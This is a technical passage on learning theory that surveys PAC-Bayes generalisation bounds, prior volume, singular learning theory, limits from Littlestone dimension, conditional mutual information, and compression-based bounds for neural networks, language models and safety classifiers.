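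### Prior mass in place of a count

Let A be a set of parameters that all do well on the training data, and let Q be the prior restricted to A. Inside A, the ratio Q(h)/P(h) is 1/P(A) everywhere, so

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(A)).

No other distribution confined to A has a smaller divergence. For a finite class with equal weights, P(A) is the share of hypotheses that belong to A. For continuous parameters, it is the share of volume, weighted by the prior. In both cases, it takes an average of 1/P(A) draws from the prior to find a good hypothesis. Cut-offs in A that differ only in the seventh decimal place, which the union bound counted separately, now all add to P(A) and make the bound smaller.

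The size of P(A) depends on how strict we are about what is good. Let A contain the parameters whose true loss is within ε of the lowest possible, and suppose the prior density is positive around the best parameters. In a regular model, the loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards from it in every direction, roughly like a quadratic bowl. The set A is then an ellipsoid. Its radius in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(p/2), and

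ln(1/P(A)) = (p/2) ln(1/ε) + a constant.

When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, m examples cannot reliably distinguish parameters whose expected losses differ by much less than 1/m. Setting ε = 1/m gives about (p/2) ln m, which is the penalty for extra parameters in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For p = 1,000 and m = 100,000 it is about 5,756, close to the 6,298 for d ln(2em/d) in the VC inequality.

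Alquier states the general result that if ln(1/P(A)) is at most d ln(C/ε) for some constants C and d, then a Gibbs posterior with a suitable λ has an expected true error that exceeds the lowest possible by at most order √((d/m) ln(m/d)). This has the same form as the VC bound, but d describes the prior mass near the best hypotheses instead of the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

### The learning coefficient

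Neural networks are not regular, because many different weights compute the same function. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the right answer is always 0. Its squared error is proportional to (w₁w₂)², which is zero along both axes of the parameter space. A regular model with two parameters might have the loss w₁² + w₂², which is zero only at the origin. Suppose the prior is uniform over the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.0001. The region where (w₁w₂)² is at most ε is cross-shaped and fills 5.6% of the square, while the region where w₁² + w₂² is at most ε is a disc that fills 0.008%. So ln(1/P(A)) is 2.9 for the network and 9.5 for the regular model.

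Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes such cases. If the loss is an analytic function of the parameters (one that equals its power series near each point), then for small ε the prior mass of A is approximately

c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(r−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold or RLCT. (It has nothing to do with Catoni's λ.) The whole number r is its multiplicity. Setting ε = 1/m gives

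ln(1/P(A)) = λ ln m − (r − 1) ln ln m + a constant.

A regular model with p parameters has λ = p/2 and r = 1. Redundant parameters can make λ smaller but not larger, provided the prior density is positive around the best parameters. The tiny network has λ = 1/2 and r = 2, while a regular model with two parameters has λ = 1.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) reach the same expression in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* by asking how many bits it takes to send a data set. The sender first describes a model and then encodes the data with it. The model's description is short if the model takes up a large volume of parameter space, because its parameters then need little precision. Assuming that some setting of the parameters generates the data exactly, they prove that this code can be longer than the ideal one by only λ ln m − (r − 1) ln ln m nats, plus a constant.

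They also compared estimates of λ with how far Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters can be compressed before their loss rises by a set amount. Models with larger estimates were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing the weights less precisely, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. But no one knows the true λ of a large transformer, so the experiment compares two imperfect measures of complexity.

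Watanabe's formulas hold in the limit of infinite data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) combines them with PAC-Bayes methods to obtain results for finite samples.

Prior volume also gives a bound that does not require independent examples. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, considers a Bayesian learner that predicts yes/no labels one at a time, starting from a uniform prior over a network's parameters. Pick any reference parameters w*, and let V be the share of the prior volume in which the network gives every possible input nearly the same label probabilities as w* does, to within ε bits. The learner's expected total loss over N labels, in bits, is then at most

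(total loss of w*) + log₂(1/V) + Nε.

The bound holds because the learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels is an average over the prior, so it is at least V times the lowest probability that any parameters in this volume give to the sequence. This requires no assumption about where the inputs come from, so the bound still holds when their distribution changes. But the parameters must match w* on every possible input, rather than on average over the training distribution, which can make V much smaller.

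### The dispute over what the coefficient explains

A small λ gives a large prior mass and a small bound. Some writers think this explains why neural networks generalise. Skalse disputes that explanation in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, arguing that nothing in the mathematics makes functions with a small λ simple or likely to be right. The volume a function takes up depends on how the parameters map to functions, and the theory applies to good and bad maps alike.

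Skalse's example is a model of polynomials of degree 4 with 15 parameters. One parameter sets the constant term, a product of two sets the coefficient of x, a product of three sets the coefficient of x², and so on. Skalse claims that x⁴ has a lower λ in this model than simpler functions that fit the same data point, so the learner would prefer it. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of Urdshals and Lau, replied in the comments but wasn't sure which function had the lower λ. But if the data determine the whole polynomial, λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the model, because each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero.

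But as Murfet accepted, other models do behave as Skalse describes. Suppose a model with parameter u predicts (1 − u³)x². Around u = 0 the coefficient hardly changes, so the function x² has λ = 1/6, while the zero function, at u = 1, has λ = 1/2. The more complicated function takes up far more volume only because of how the model is parameterized.

Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, given that the BIC penalises every parameter. Murfet thinks singular learning theory is close to answering this, although its results for infinite data and Bayesian learners may not apply to real training. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on real-world data. Murfet agreed that the theory is far from answering the second question, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

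Murfet and Skalse still disagree about how much the theory contributes to the second question. Murfet cites a formula by Watanabe in which the expected error is roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/m, where L₀ is the lowest achievable loss and ν is the singular fluctuation, another quantity from the theory. This reduces the question to why L₀, λ and ν are all small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepts the reduction but thinks it is more promising to study the map from parameters to functions directly.

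The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every prior, even one that favours absurd functions, but the bound is small only if the prior gives enough mass to hypotheses that fit the data. Whether a network's architecture produces such a prior is an empirical question.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Skalse's own explanation is that randomly chosen weights are far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one, and that gradient descent finds each function about as often as random sampling would if it kept only weights that fit the data. Other researchers call a similar idea the volume hypothesis. If that hypothesis were exactly true, training would draw from the prior P restricted to the set A of good parameters, and the divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound would be ln(1/P(A)).

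Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate this kind of prior mass for individual networks. Their prior is the normal distribution used to initialize the weights. They start from the trained weights, pick a random direction, and measure how far they can move before the average KL divergence between the network's original and new output probabilities exceeds 0.01. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the volume of the surrounding region.

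In a space with millions of dimensions, a few very long directions account for almost all of the volume. Randomly sampled directions usually miss them, so the resulting estimate can be too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often, using statistics that the Adam training algorithm already collects. Their estimates are still usually too low, by an unknown amount.

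For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate the probability at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. In a PAC-Bayes bound, this would be a divergence of about 829 million, or 27 per parameter, which is more than the 22.2 per parameter from counting 32-bit settings. The true divergence is probably lower. At the estimated divergence, the added term would fall below 1 only with more than 414 million independent examples.

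Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, then trained another with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted their ordinary training data well, but the second, "poisoned" network generalised worse. Its estimated volume was also smaller, even though the images used to measure the volume did not come from the poisoned set. The volume around a network also generally shrank during training, as expected if the network was storing more information.

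One result fits singular learning theory less well. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cut-off, the volume changed roughly as the cut-off to the power p/2, as it would for a regular model, but published estimates of the learning coefficient are well below p/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference arises because they measured changes in the network's outputs instead of its loss, or because the normal prior limits how much volume flat directions can contribute.

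*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the volume hypothesis concerns the total volume of all solutions that generalise about equally well, so many small regions can together have more volume than a few large ones. An estimate of the volume around one trained network can therefore miss most of the total.

Direct tests of the volume hypothesis replace gradient descent with guessing weights at random until some fit the data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, analysed this for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. They proved that guessing generalises worse as the network gets wider, and that gradient descent does better in such a case. They also proved that guessing generalises better as the network gets deeper. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*,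 estimated what share of the weight space gives each combination of training and test accuracy in networks with binary weights. Gradient-based learning generalised better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. They suggest that earlier experiments disagreed about the hypothesis because their training sets differed in size.

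## Can PAC-Bayes prove everything that VC dimension proves?

In the blood test, the PAC-Bayes bound requires more and more patients as the readings cluster more tightly around the true cut-off. The VC dimension of the cut-offs is 1 however the readings are distributed, and the geometric proof still requires only 60 patients.

### The price of a cut-off

Suppose the scale allows N cut-offs. The prior P spreads a total weight of 1 over them, so at least one cut-off gets 1/N or less. Suppose also that half the patients are sick and have a reading exactly at that cut-off, while the other half are healthy and read one step lower. Every other cut-off misdiagnoses half of these patients. A posterior with all its weight on the right cut-off has a divergence of at least ln N. Allowing a true error of ε lowers this bound only slightly, because the posterior must still put a weight of at least 1 − 2ε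 on the right cut-off, which makes the divergence at least (1 − 2ε) ln N − ln 2.

With exact real numbers, N can be as large as we like, so for every prior there are populations that make the divergence arbitrarily large. On a computer, ln N is only 44 for 64-bit readings. Whether a divergence of this size matters depends on the form of the bound. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) calculates that, with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, Catoni's bound can guarantee an error of 1.5% only if the prior gives a weight above 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to predictors with a training error below 1.65%. If only one cut-off has a training error that low and the prior is uniform, the bound cannot give this guarantee for scales with more than about 190 billion steps. At zero training error, the Seeger–Langford form would give 1.5% even if N had nearly 390 digits.

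### Livni and Moran's theorem

This argument chooses the population after the prior, but the PAC-Bayes theorem only forbids the prior to depend on the sample. The prior may depend on the distribution D, even though the learner doesn't know D, because the proof can use a prior that the learner never computes. Someone who knew the population above could put all the prior's weight on the right cut-off, and the divergence would be zero.

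Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that this freedom is not enough. Take any learner, any sample size m and any number K, however large. Then there is a distribution D, which some cut-off labels perfectly, such that for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

KL(Q‖P) > K or L(Q) > 1/4.

D may depend on the learner, m and K. The prior may depend on D and the learner, but not on the sample. The learner can be of any kind, including one that adds noise or returns rules that are not cut-offs. If the learner is accurate on 99% of samples from D, its divergence must exceed K on at least 5% of them.

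No single distribution is hard for every learner. A learner designed for a known distribution of readings can use only about 1/ε cut-offs, placed at evenly spaced percentiles. A uniform prior over these cut-offs gives a divergence of at most about ln(1/ε), or 3.0 for ε = 0.05, whatever N is. The hard distribution in the proof therefore has to depend on the learner.

It does so with Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics about regular patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. A huge set of possible readings contains a large subset on which the learner's predictions depend, to a close approximation, only on the order of the readings and their labels, not on their numerical values. Let D be uniform over this subset, with the true cut-off in the middle.

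An accurate learner must usually answer "healthy" for low readings and "sick" for high ones. Between two neighbouring readings in the sample, its probability of answering "sick" is roughly constant, so the probability must jump at some recorded reading, by an amount of order 1/m or more. Now hold the other records fixed and slide this reading through the k positions between its neighbours. The order of the readings stays the same, so the jump moves along with the reading. Each position gives a different posterior, and a binary search using a few draws from the posterior can locate its jump. A single prior cannot give much weight to all k locations. For a randomly chosen position, with probability at least 1/4, the divergence is at least of order

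(size of the jump)² × ln k / ln ln k,

which grows without limit as the subset grows.

The subset is tiny compared with the whole scale, because the Ramsey argument takes the logarithm of N about m times. The theorem therefore shows only that a useful PAC-Bayes bound needs on the order of log* N examples, where log* N is the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to bring it to 1 or less. For 64-bit readings, log* N is 5. Livni and Moran call this mild dependence on N perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. The theorem settles what PAC-Bayes can prove about exact real numbers, but it does not rule out a useful bound on a real computer.

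Richer classes, such as linear classifiers and neural networks, also contain cut-offs, so the problem arises there too for some distributions. The 5.7% bound for the noisy linear classifier is consistent with this because it relied on few inputs lying close to the boundary.

### Which classes a prior can cover

The right measure for these classes is the Littlestone dimension, which is defined by a guessing game. An opponent names a reading and the learner predicts its label. The opponent can declare the prediction wrong only if some hypothesis in the class fits all the answers so far, including this one. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force. For cut-offs, the opponent can keep naming a reading near the middle of the remaining range, so each answer leaves about half the remaining cut-offs possible. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) gives the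 exact value for N readings as log₂(N + 1) rounded down. The dimension is 19 for a million readings and infinite on the real line.

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) collects earlier results showing that, if the prior may depend on D, a class has a PAC learner whose divergence grows more slowly than m exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. These are also the classes that can be learned under approximate differential privacy, which requires that changing one record barely alters the probabilities of the learner's outputs. *Finite Littlestone Dimension Implies Finite Information Complexity* (2022) bounds the information that such a learner's output carries about its data by roughly 2^d, where d is here the Littlestone dimension, and leaves open how small that information can be.

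The condition is stricter if one prior has to serve every distribution. Moran and colleagues proved that it is then the same as the condition for pure differential privacy, a stronger form of the privacy requirement. There must be a polynomial q and, for each m, a prior that gives a total weight of at least 1/q(m) to the hypotheses that fit any given realizable sample of size m. The learner can then draw hypotheses from the prior until one fits the sample, and the divergence of its output distribution from the prior is of order ln m. Linear classifiers meet this condition if all inputs are at least a fixed distance from the boundary. Cut-offs on a line do not, because two readings with different labels can be arbitrarily close together.

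### A prior that depends on the ghost sample

The ghost-sample proof of the VC inequality suggests a fix. The proof conditions on the m pairs of records, so the only remaining randomness is in the coin tosses that decide which record in each pair belongs to the training sample. The prior therefore has to be independent only of the coin tosses, which means it may depend on all 2m records but not on which of them the learner saw.

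The class produces at most Π(2m) labellings of the 2m records. Let P give each of these labellings the same weight, and let Q put all its weight on the labelling that the learner's hypothesis ĥ produces. Then

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln Π(2m) ≤ d ln(2em/d).

The PAC-Bayes proof now works with Δ = λ(L̂′ − L̂), where L̂′ is the error rate on the ghost sample and λ > 0. For a fixed labelling, Hoeffding's lemma limits the expected value of e^Δ over the coins to exp(λ²/(2m)). The change of measure carries this over to ĥ:

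(expected value of exp( λ(L̂′(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)) − ln Π(2m) )) ≤ exp(λ²/(2m)).

Since ĥ does not depend on the ghost sample, the average of L̂′(ĥ) over ghost samples is L(ĥ). By Jensen's inequality, the statement stays true if we replace L̂′(ĥ) by this average. Markov's inequality and the best choice of λ then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + √( 2 (ln Π(2m) + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

This is the VC rate, derived from a KL term. For the linear classifier with 1,000 coefficients and 100,000 examples, the added term is 0.36, half the 0.71 from the VC inequality. Averaging over the ghost sample avoids the step where the earlier proof replaced ε with ε/2, which removes one of that proof's two factors of four. For cut-offs and 100 patients, the divergence is at most ln 201, or 5.3, no matter how fine the scale is or where the readings fall.

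We never collect the ghost sample, so we cannot write this prior down. The bound only needs an upper limit on the divergence that holds for every ghost sample, and the growth function gives one. But the bound then depends on the number of labellings again, so it is still vacuous for a class that can produce every labelling. A prior that favours some labellings over others could give a tighter bound.

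Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, credit Jean-Yves Audibert and Olivier Catoni with introducing priors of this kind. Training a prior on part of the data is a different method, since it uses some of the training examples in full and none of the others. Priors of Audibert and Catoni's kind also work for learners whose output depends on only k of the m examples. Let the prior be the distribution obtained by choosing k of the 2m records at random and applying the learner's rule to them. The divergence is then at most k ln(2m). The clinic's method is an example with k = 1, because its cut-off is the lowest reading among the sick patients.

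### One bit per example

Mutual information measures how much the learner's output reveals about its training data. It equals the average divergence from the best prior when the prior is allowed to depend on D, so it has the same problem with cut-offs. The clinic's cut-off is some patient's reading, and a real number has infinitely many digits, so the mutual information can be infinite.

*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) avoids this by assuming that all 2m records are known. Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much the output then reveals about the coins. Each coin carries one bit, so CMI is at most m bits. A learner that publishes only k of its examples has a CMI of k bits. Grünwald and colleagues show that CMI is also the smallest average divergence that any prior based on the unordered pairs can achieve. The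 best such prior is the learner's output distribution, averaged over all 2^m coin outcomes.

Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the expected gap between training error and true error is at most √(2 CMI/m), where CMI is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the learner always fits its training data perfectly, its expected true error is at most 3 CMI/m.

They also prove that every class of VC dimension d has an empirical risk minimiser with a CMI of at most d ln m + 2. This minimiser breaks ties for the lowest training error by choosing whichever hypothesis comes first in an order fixed beforehand. If we relabel all 2m records with the returned hypothesis's predictions and run the minimiser on them, it returns the same hypothesis. The labelling of the 2m records therefore determines the output, so there are at most Π(2m) possible outputs. For the linear classifier, using the bound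 of 6,298 on ln Π(2m), the expected error in the realizable case is at most 19%. The classical bound was 18% and held with probability 95%, not just on average.

Tie-breaking matters because a minimiser could choose, among all the cut-offs that fit, one whose later decimal digits encode the entire training set. Its CMI would be close to the maximum, although its predictions would be as good as those of other cut-offs that fit. Evaluated CMI, a variant that Steinke and Zakynthinou also proposed, removes this problem by counting only what the errors on the 2m records reveal. A lemma in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) uses the predictions on these records in the same way and shows that they reveal at most ln Π(2m) for any learner that chooses from the class, however it breaks ties.

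Because CMI is an average, a CMI bound cannot guarantee a failure probability below about CMI/m. For example, a learner that memorises its data with probability p, and otherwise returns a fixed rule, has a CMI of about pm but can fail with probability p. The PAC-Bayes version does not have this limitation, because it depends on the failure probability δ only through a logarithm.

Grünwald and colleagues also improved the rate when labels are noisy. Suppose each patient's label has an independent chance of about 10% of disagreeing with the true cut-off. The training error then stays near 10% however many records the clinic has, and ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds shrink only like √(KL/m). Their bound exploits the fact that a cut-off which disagrees with the best one on many patients must also have a clearly higher error. For an empirical risk minimiser with consistent tie-breaking, it limits the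 expected gap to about 36 ln(2m)/m in this example. With 100,000 patients that is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 1.6 from the square-root form. With 1,000 patients the square-root form still gives the smaller bound. On any single sample, the gap also fluctuates by order 1/√m, as it would for one rule fixed in advance.

### The last logarithm

For cut-offs, the general bound on CMI grows like ln m, but Steinke and Zakynthinou show a smaller bound for the clinic's method. Among the sick patients in the 2m records, the one with the lowest reading is in the training sample with probability 1/2, and then sets the cut-off. If that patient is not in the sample, the one with the next-lowest reading sets the cut-off with probability at least 1/2, and so on. The resulting cut-off therefore carries less than two bits of information, whatever m is. With 60 patients, this limits the expected error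 to 6.9%, while the geometric argument gives a limit of 1.6%.

Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that every class has a learner with a CMI of order d, with no logarithm. *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) refuted this for proper learners, which must return a hypothesis from the class. In some classes, proper learners need the extra factor of ln(1/ε) in their sample size, which a CMI of order d would rule out. For some classes, no function of the VC dimension alone bounds the CMI of a proper learner.

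*The optimal information complexity of VC Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, October 2026) removed the logarithm for evaluated CMI in the realizable case, using a learner that need not stay within the class. The learner shuffles the data, splits them into five parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A classifier may behave differently on the records it trained on, which would reveal the coins. But when the vote is wrong about a record, at least three classifiers are wrong, and at least two of those did not train on the part containing that record. Given the learner's own random choices, the errors of these two are independent, so the chance that both are wrong is roughly the square of the chance that one is. This is small enough to keep the total information at order d and the expected error at order d/m.

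The constants are again very large. If the five classifiers come from the one-inclusion graph algorithm, the theorem bounds evaluated CMI by about 9,600d, which is smaller than d ln(2em/d) only when m/d has more than 4,000 digits. For plain CMI, which measures all the information the output reveals, it is still unknown whether any learner can achieve order d for every class.

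## How tight are PAC-Bayes bounds for trained networks and language models?

Anyone with a trained network and its training data can compute a PAC-Bayes bound for that network, whatever the training method. The difficulty is finding a posterior that has low training error and is close to a prior chosen in advance.

### Adding noise to the weights

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana computed such bounds for networks with two hidden units. After training a network, they looked for the amount of normally distributed noise in each weight alone that lowered the training accuracy by a set target, such as 1 percentage point. Adding noise to all the weights at once lowers the accuracy further, so they shrank all the noise levels by a common factor until the total drop in accuracy matched the target. Weights that hardly affect the predictions then have more noise and add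 little to the divergence.

The experiments used only 100 artificial cases for one network and 200 cases from a public data set for another. The best earlier bound on the error rate of such networks was around 100 on these problems, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The new bounds were two to three orders of magnitude lower and were not vacuous.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) explain in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that this method does not work for large networks. When a network has hundreds of thousands of weights, changing one often has almost no effect, so testing them one at a time reveals little about how much noise the network can tolerate in all of them at once. They instead applied gradient descent to the bound itself. Starting from a trained network, they adjusted all the weights, and a separate noise level for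 each, to minimize the sum of the training error and the divergence term. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, so the divergence depends on how far training moved the weights rather than on how large they are.

Dziugaite and Roy used 55,000 MNIST images, with digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. A network with one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 weights had a test error of 1.8%. The noisy version had a test error of 3.4%, and the bound on its error was 16.1%. The divergence was 5,144, or about 0.011 per weight, whereas counting the settings of 32-bit weights would give 22.2 per weight. They used the Seeger–Langford form of the bound; the square-root form would have given about 24%.

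Across six architectures trained on the true labels, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The largest network, with 2.4 million weights, had the highest bound, although its test error of 1.5% was slightly lower than that of the 600-unit network. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the 600-unit network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous.

### Compressing the network

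Another approach avoids random predictions by compressing the trained network. The researcher rounds the weights to a few allowed values (quantisation) and encodes the result as a string of C bits. The weighted union bound then applies to this single quantised network.

The weight 2^(−C) is valid only if no string is the beginning of another. To allow any strings, the researcher can give those of length C a total weight of 1/C² and divide it equally among them, since 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is less than 1. Each string then has weight 2^(−C)/C², and with probability at least 1 − δ every network h with a description of at least two bits satisfies

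L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The extra term, 2 ln C, is a small overhead for recording the string's length. The string must contain all the data-dependent information needed to rebuild the network, including the list of allowed values. The decoding program doesn't count toward the length if the researcher fixes it before seeing the data.

The bound's tightness depends on C/m, the number of bits per training example. For a network with no training errors, the Seeger–Langford form gives a bound of about 1 − 2^(−C/m), which is 50% at one bit per example and 7% at a tenth of a bit.

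In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) combined compression with noise. They removed all but 1.5% of the 431,000 weights in LeNet-5 and rounded the rest to 16 values, which reduced the network's description from 168 kilobytes to 8.1. The compressed network still worked with some noise in its weights, so their exact values contained unnecessary detail. Discounting that detail reduced the effective size to 6.2 kilobytes, or about 0.85 bits for each of the 60,000 MNIST images. The bound on the error was 46%.

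For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compressed MobileNet, a small network, to an effective size of 350 kilobytes, or about 2.4 bits per training image. Its training error was 35%, and the bound on its test error was 96.5%. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is not vacuous, but it is far too weak for practical use. They estimated that an effective size of 30 kilobytes would give a sharp bound for a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy. The Seeger–Langford form of the bound would then limit the error to about 33%, compared with a test error of 30%.

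In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) restricted the training itself instead of training a full network and then removing weights. They trained a short vector w and multiplied it by a fixed random matrix to get each weight's change from its initial value. Only w needs to be encoded, because a program can regenerate the matrix. They quantised the entries of w to a few values, which they adjusted during training, and gave the more common values shorter codes.

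| Data set | Bound with the 2018 method | Bound with the 2022 method | 2022 method, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ten digits) | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

For the last column, Lotfi and colleagues used some of the examples to train a first network and built the prior around it. They then continued training and computed the bound using only the remaining examples. The prior does not depend on those remaining examples, so the theorem applies. The divergence is small because the final network differs little from the first.

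These bounds are much lower, but Lotfi and colleagues doubt that they explain much about why networks generalise. The first network does not depend on the remaining examples, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error directly from its performance on them. On CIFAR-10, this held-out bound was about as good as the earlier PAC-Bayes bounds with priors trained on part of the data, or better. Most of the learning had happened before the PAC-Bayes bound was applied. Lotfi and colleagues therefore use the weaker bounds, whose priors use none of the data, to study generalisation.

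### An 80-bit change to a language model

Compression bounds for language models followed in 2024, in two papers led by Sanae Lotfi. Those bounds concerned a model's own errors in predicting the next token, according to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026). One of Lotfi's papers combined training in a random subspace with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds to each weight matrix an adaptor, which is the product of two much smaller matrices.

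A later variant, TinyLoRA, trains only a few numbers, which multiply fixed random matrices. Lamb and colleagues used it on Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters in 32 layers. Their smallest version trains one number per layer and stores it in 2 bits, for a total of 64 bits. Turning these 2-bit codes back into weights also requires a scale. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so they used one 16-bit scale s for all the layers. Each trained number is then −s, 0 or s, and the whole adaptor takes 80 bits.

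With m = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is

√( (55.5 + 8.8 + 3.0) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.058.

If the adaptor makes mistakes on 10% of the training examples, its true error is at most about 16%. With separate scales, the adaptor would take 576 bits and the added term would be 0.144.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of models trained this way. It uses Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and four large sets of problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

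The model draws each token at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Zhu and colleagues treated the random numbers used to sample each answer as part of the data. Once the question and the random numbers are fixed, the answer depends only on the weights, so the usual argument with Hoeffding's inequality and the weighted union bound applies.

They first trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA adaptor, which was too large for a useful bound. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers. The student's adaptor had 3,984 trained numbers, each rounded to one of five values, and its description took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. This two-stage method works because the bound charges only for the final adaptor, however complicated the search for it was. Training the small adaptor directly by reinforcement learning gave bounds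 that were 15% lower on average. (For accuracy, a higher bound is better.)

The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. For mathematics, a 7,726-bit description and 456,285 questions give a compression term of about 8.6 points. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 questions, which adds 2.2 points. For database queries, the description is slightly longer, but there are 2.5 million examples, so the two terms total about 6 points.

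The guarantee covers the student, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The teacher is more accurate but has no useful guarantee.

### Safety classifiers

Lamb and colleagues studied classifiers that take a user's request and another model's reply and label the exchange safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five of these classifiers, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of four benchmarks and compared several kinds of adaptor. They computed each bound on the same examples used for training. The table gives the range of results across the five models for adaptors with one shared scale, with ordinary LoRA for comparison.

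| Benchmark | Training examples | Test error, shared-scale adaptor | Bound, shared-scale adaptor | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, the bounds are within two percentage points of the test error. For the largest Qwen3Guard model, the bound is 16.9% and the test error is 16.2%. On Egida, a set of attempts to get around a model's safety training, the bounds are about twice the test error, but they use only 792 examples, far fewer than earlier compression bounds for language models needed.

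Lamb and colleagues also bounded the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct label, bringing the total to 40 cases. The shared-scale adaptor had the best bound in all of them. Ordinary LoRA's bound was always vacuous, even on BeaverTails, where the shortest LoRA description took 0.8 million bits.

More compression does not always improve the bound. On the two small benchmarks, 2 bits per number gave the best bounds on average. On the two large ones, 4 bits did better, because the extra bits added little to the bound per example and coarser rounding caused more mistakes.

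### Comparison with a held-out test

A researcher who wants only a guarantee can usually get a tighter one by testing the model on examples kept out of training. For Dziugaite and Roy's networks, held-out images gave error bounds of about 3%, compared with 16–22% from PAC-Bayes. If Zhu and colleagues had kept 4,096 mathematics questions out of training, fewer than 1% of the total, Hoeffding's inequality would have guaranteed an accuracy about 2 points below the measured one, instead of 11. The same method would also have worked for the teacher, because a held-out bound does not depend on the size of the adaptor. Zhu and colleagues did use a held-out test when they applied their students to problems from other domains.

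The drawback of holding out test data is greatest when labelled data are scarce, so Lamb and colleagues varied the share of examples they held out from 0.1% to 50%. With very small shares, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter than the held-out bound by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became tighter at around 10% on these two benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 percentage points of each other.

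Holding out ten per cent of Egida gives 79 test examples. A classifier that gets 12 of them wrong has an error of at most 27%, with 95% confidence, while all the PAC-Bayes bounds on Egida are at least 36%. The benefit of not holding out data is therefore small even on the smallest benchmark.

Lamb and colleagues argue that a held-out test gives no information about why a model generalises. Two adaptors with the same held-out error get the same guarantee, even if one has a description a thousand times longer. A PAC-Bayes bound relates the error to a property of the adaptor, such as its description length. This helps explain generalisation, but a user deciding whether to trust a classifier may not need an explanation.

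### What the guarantee covers

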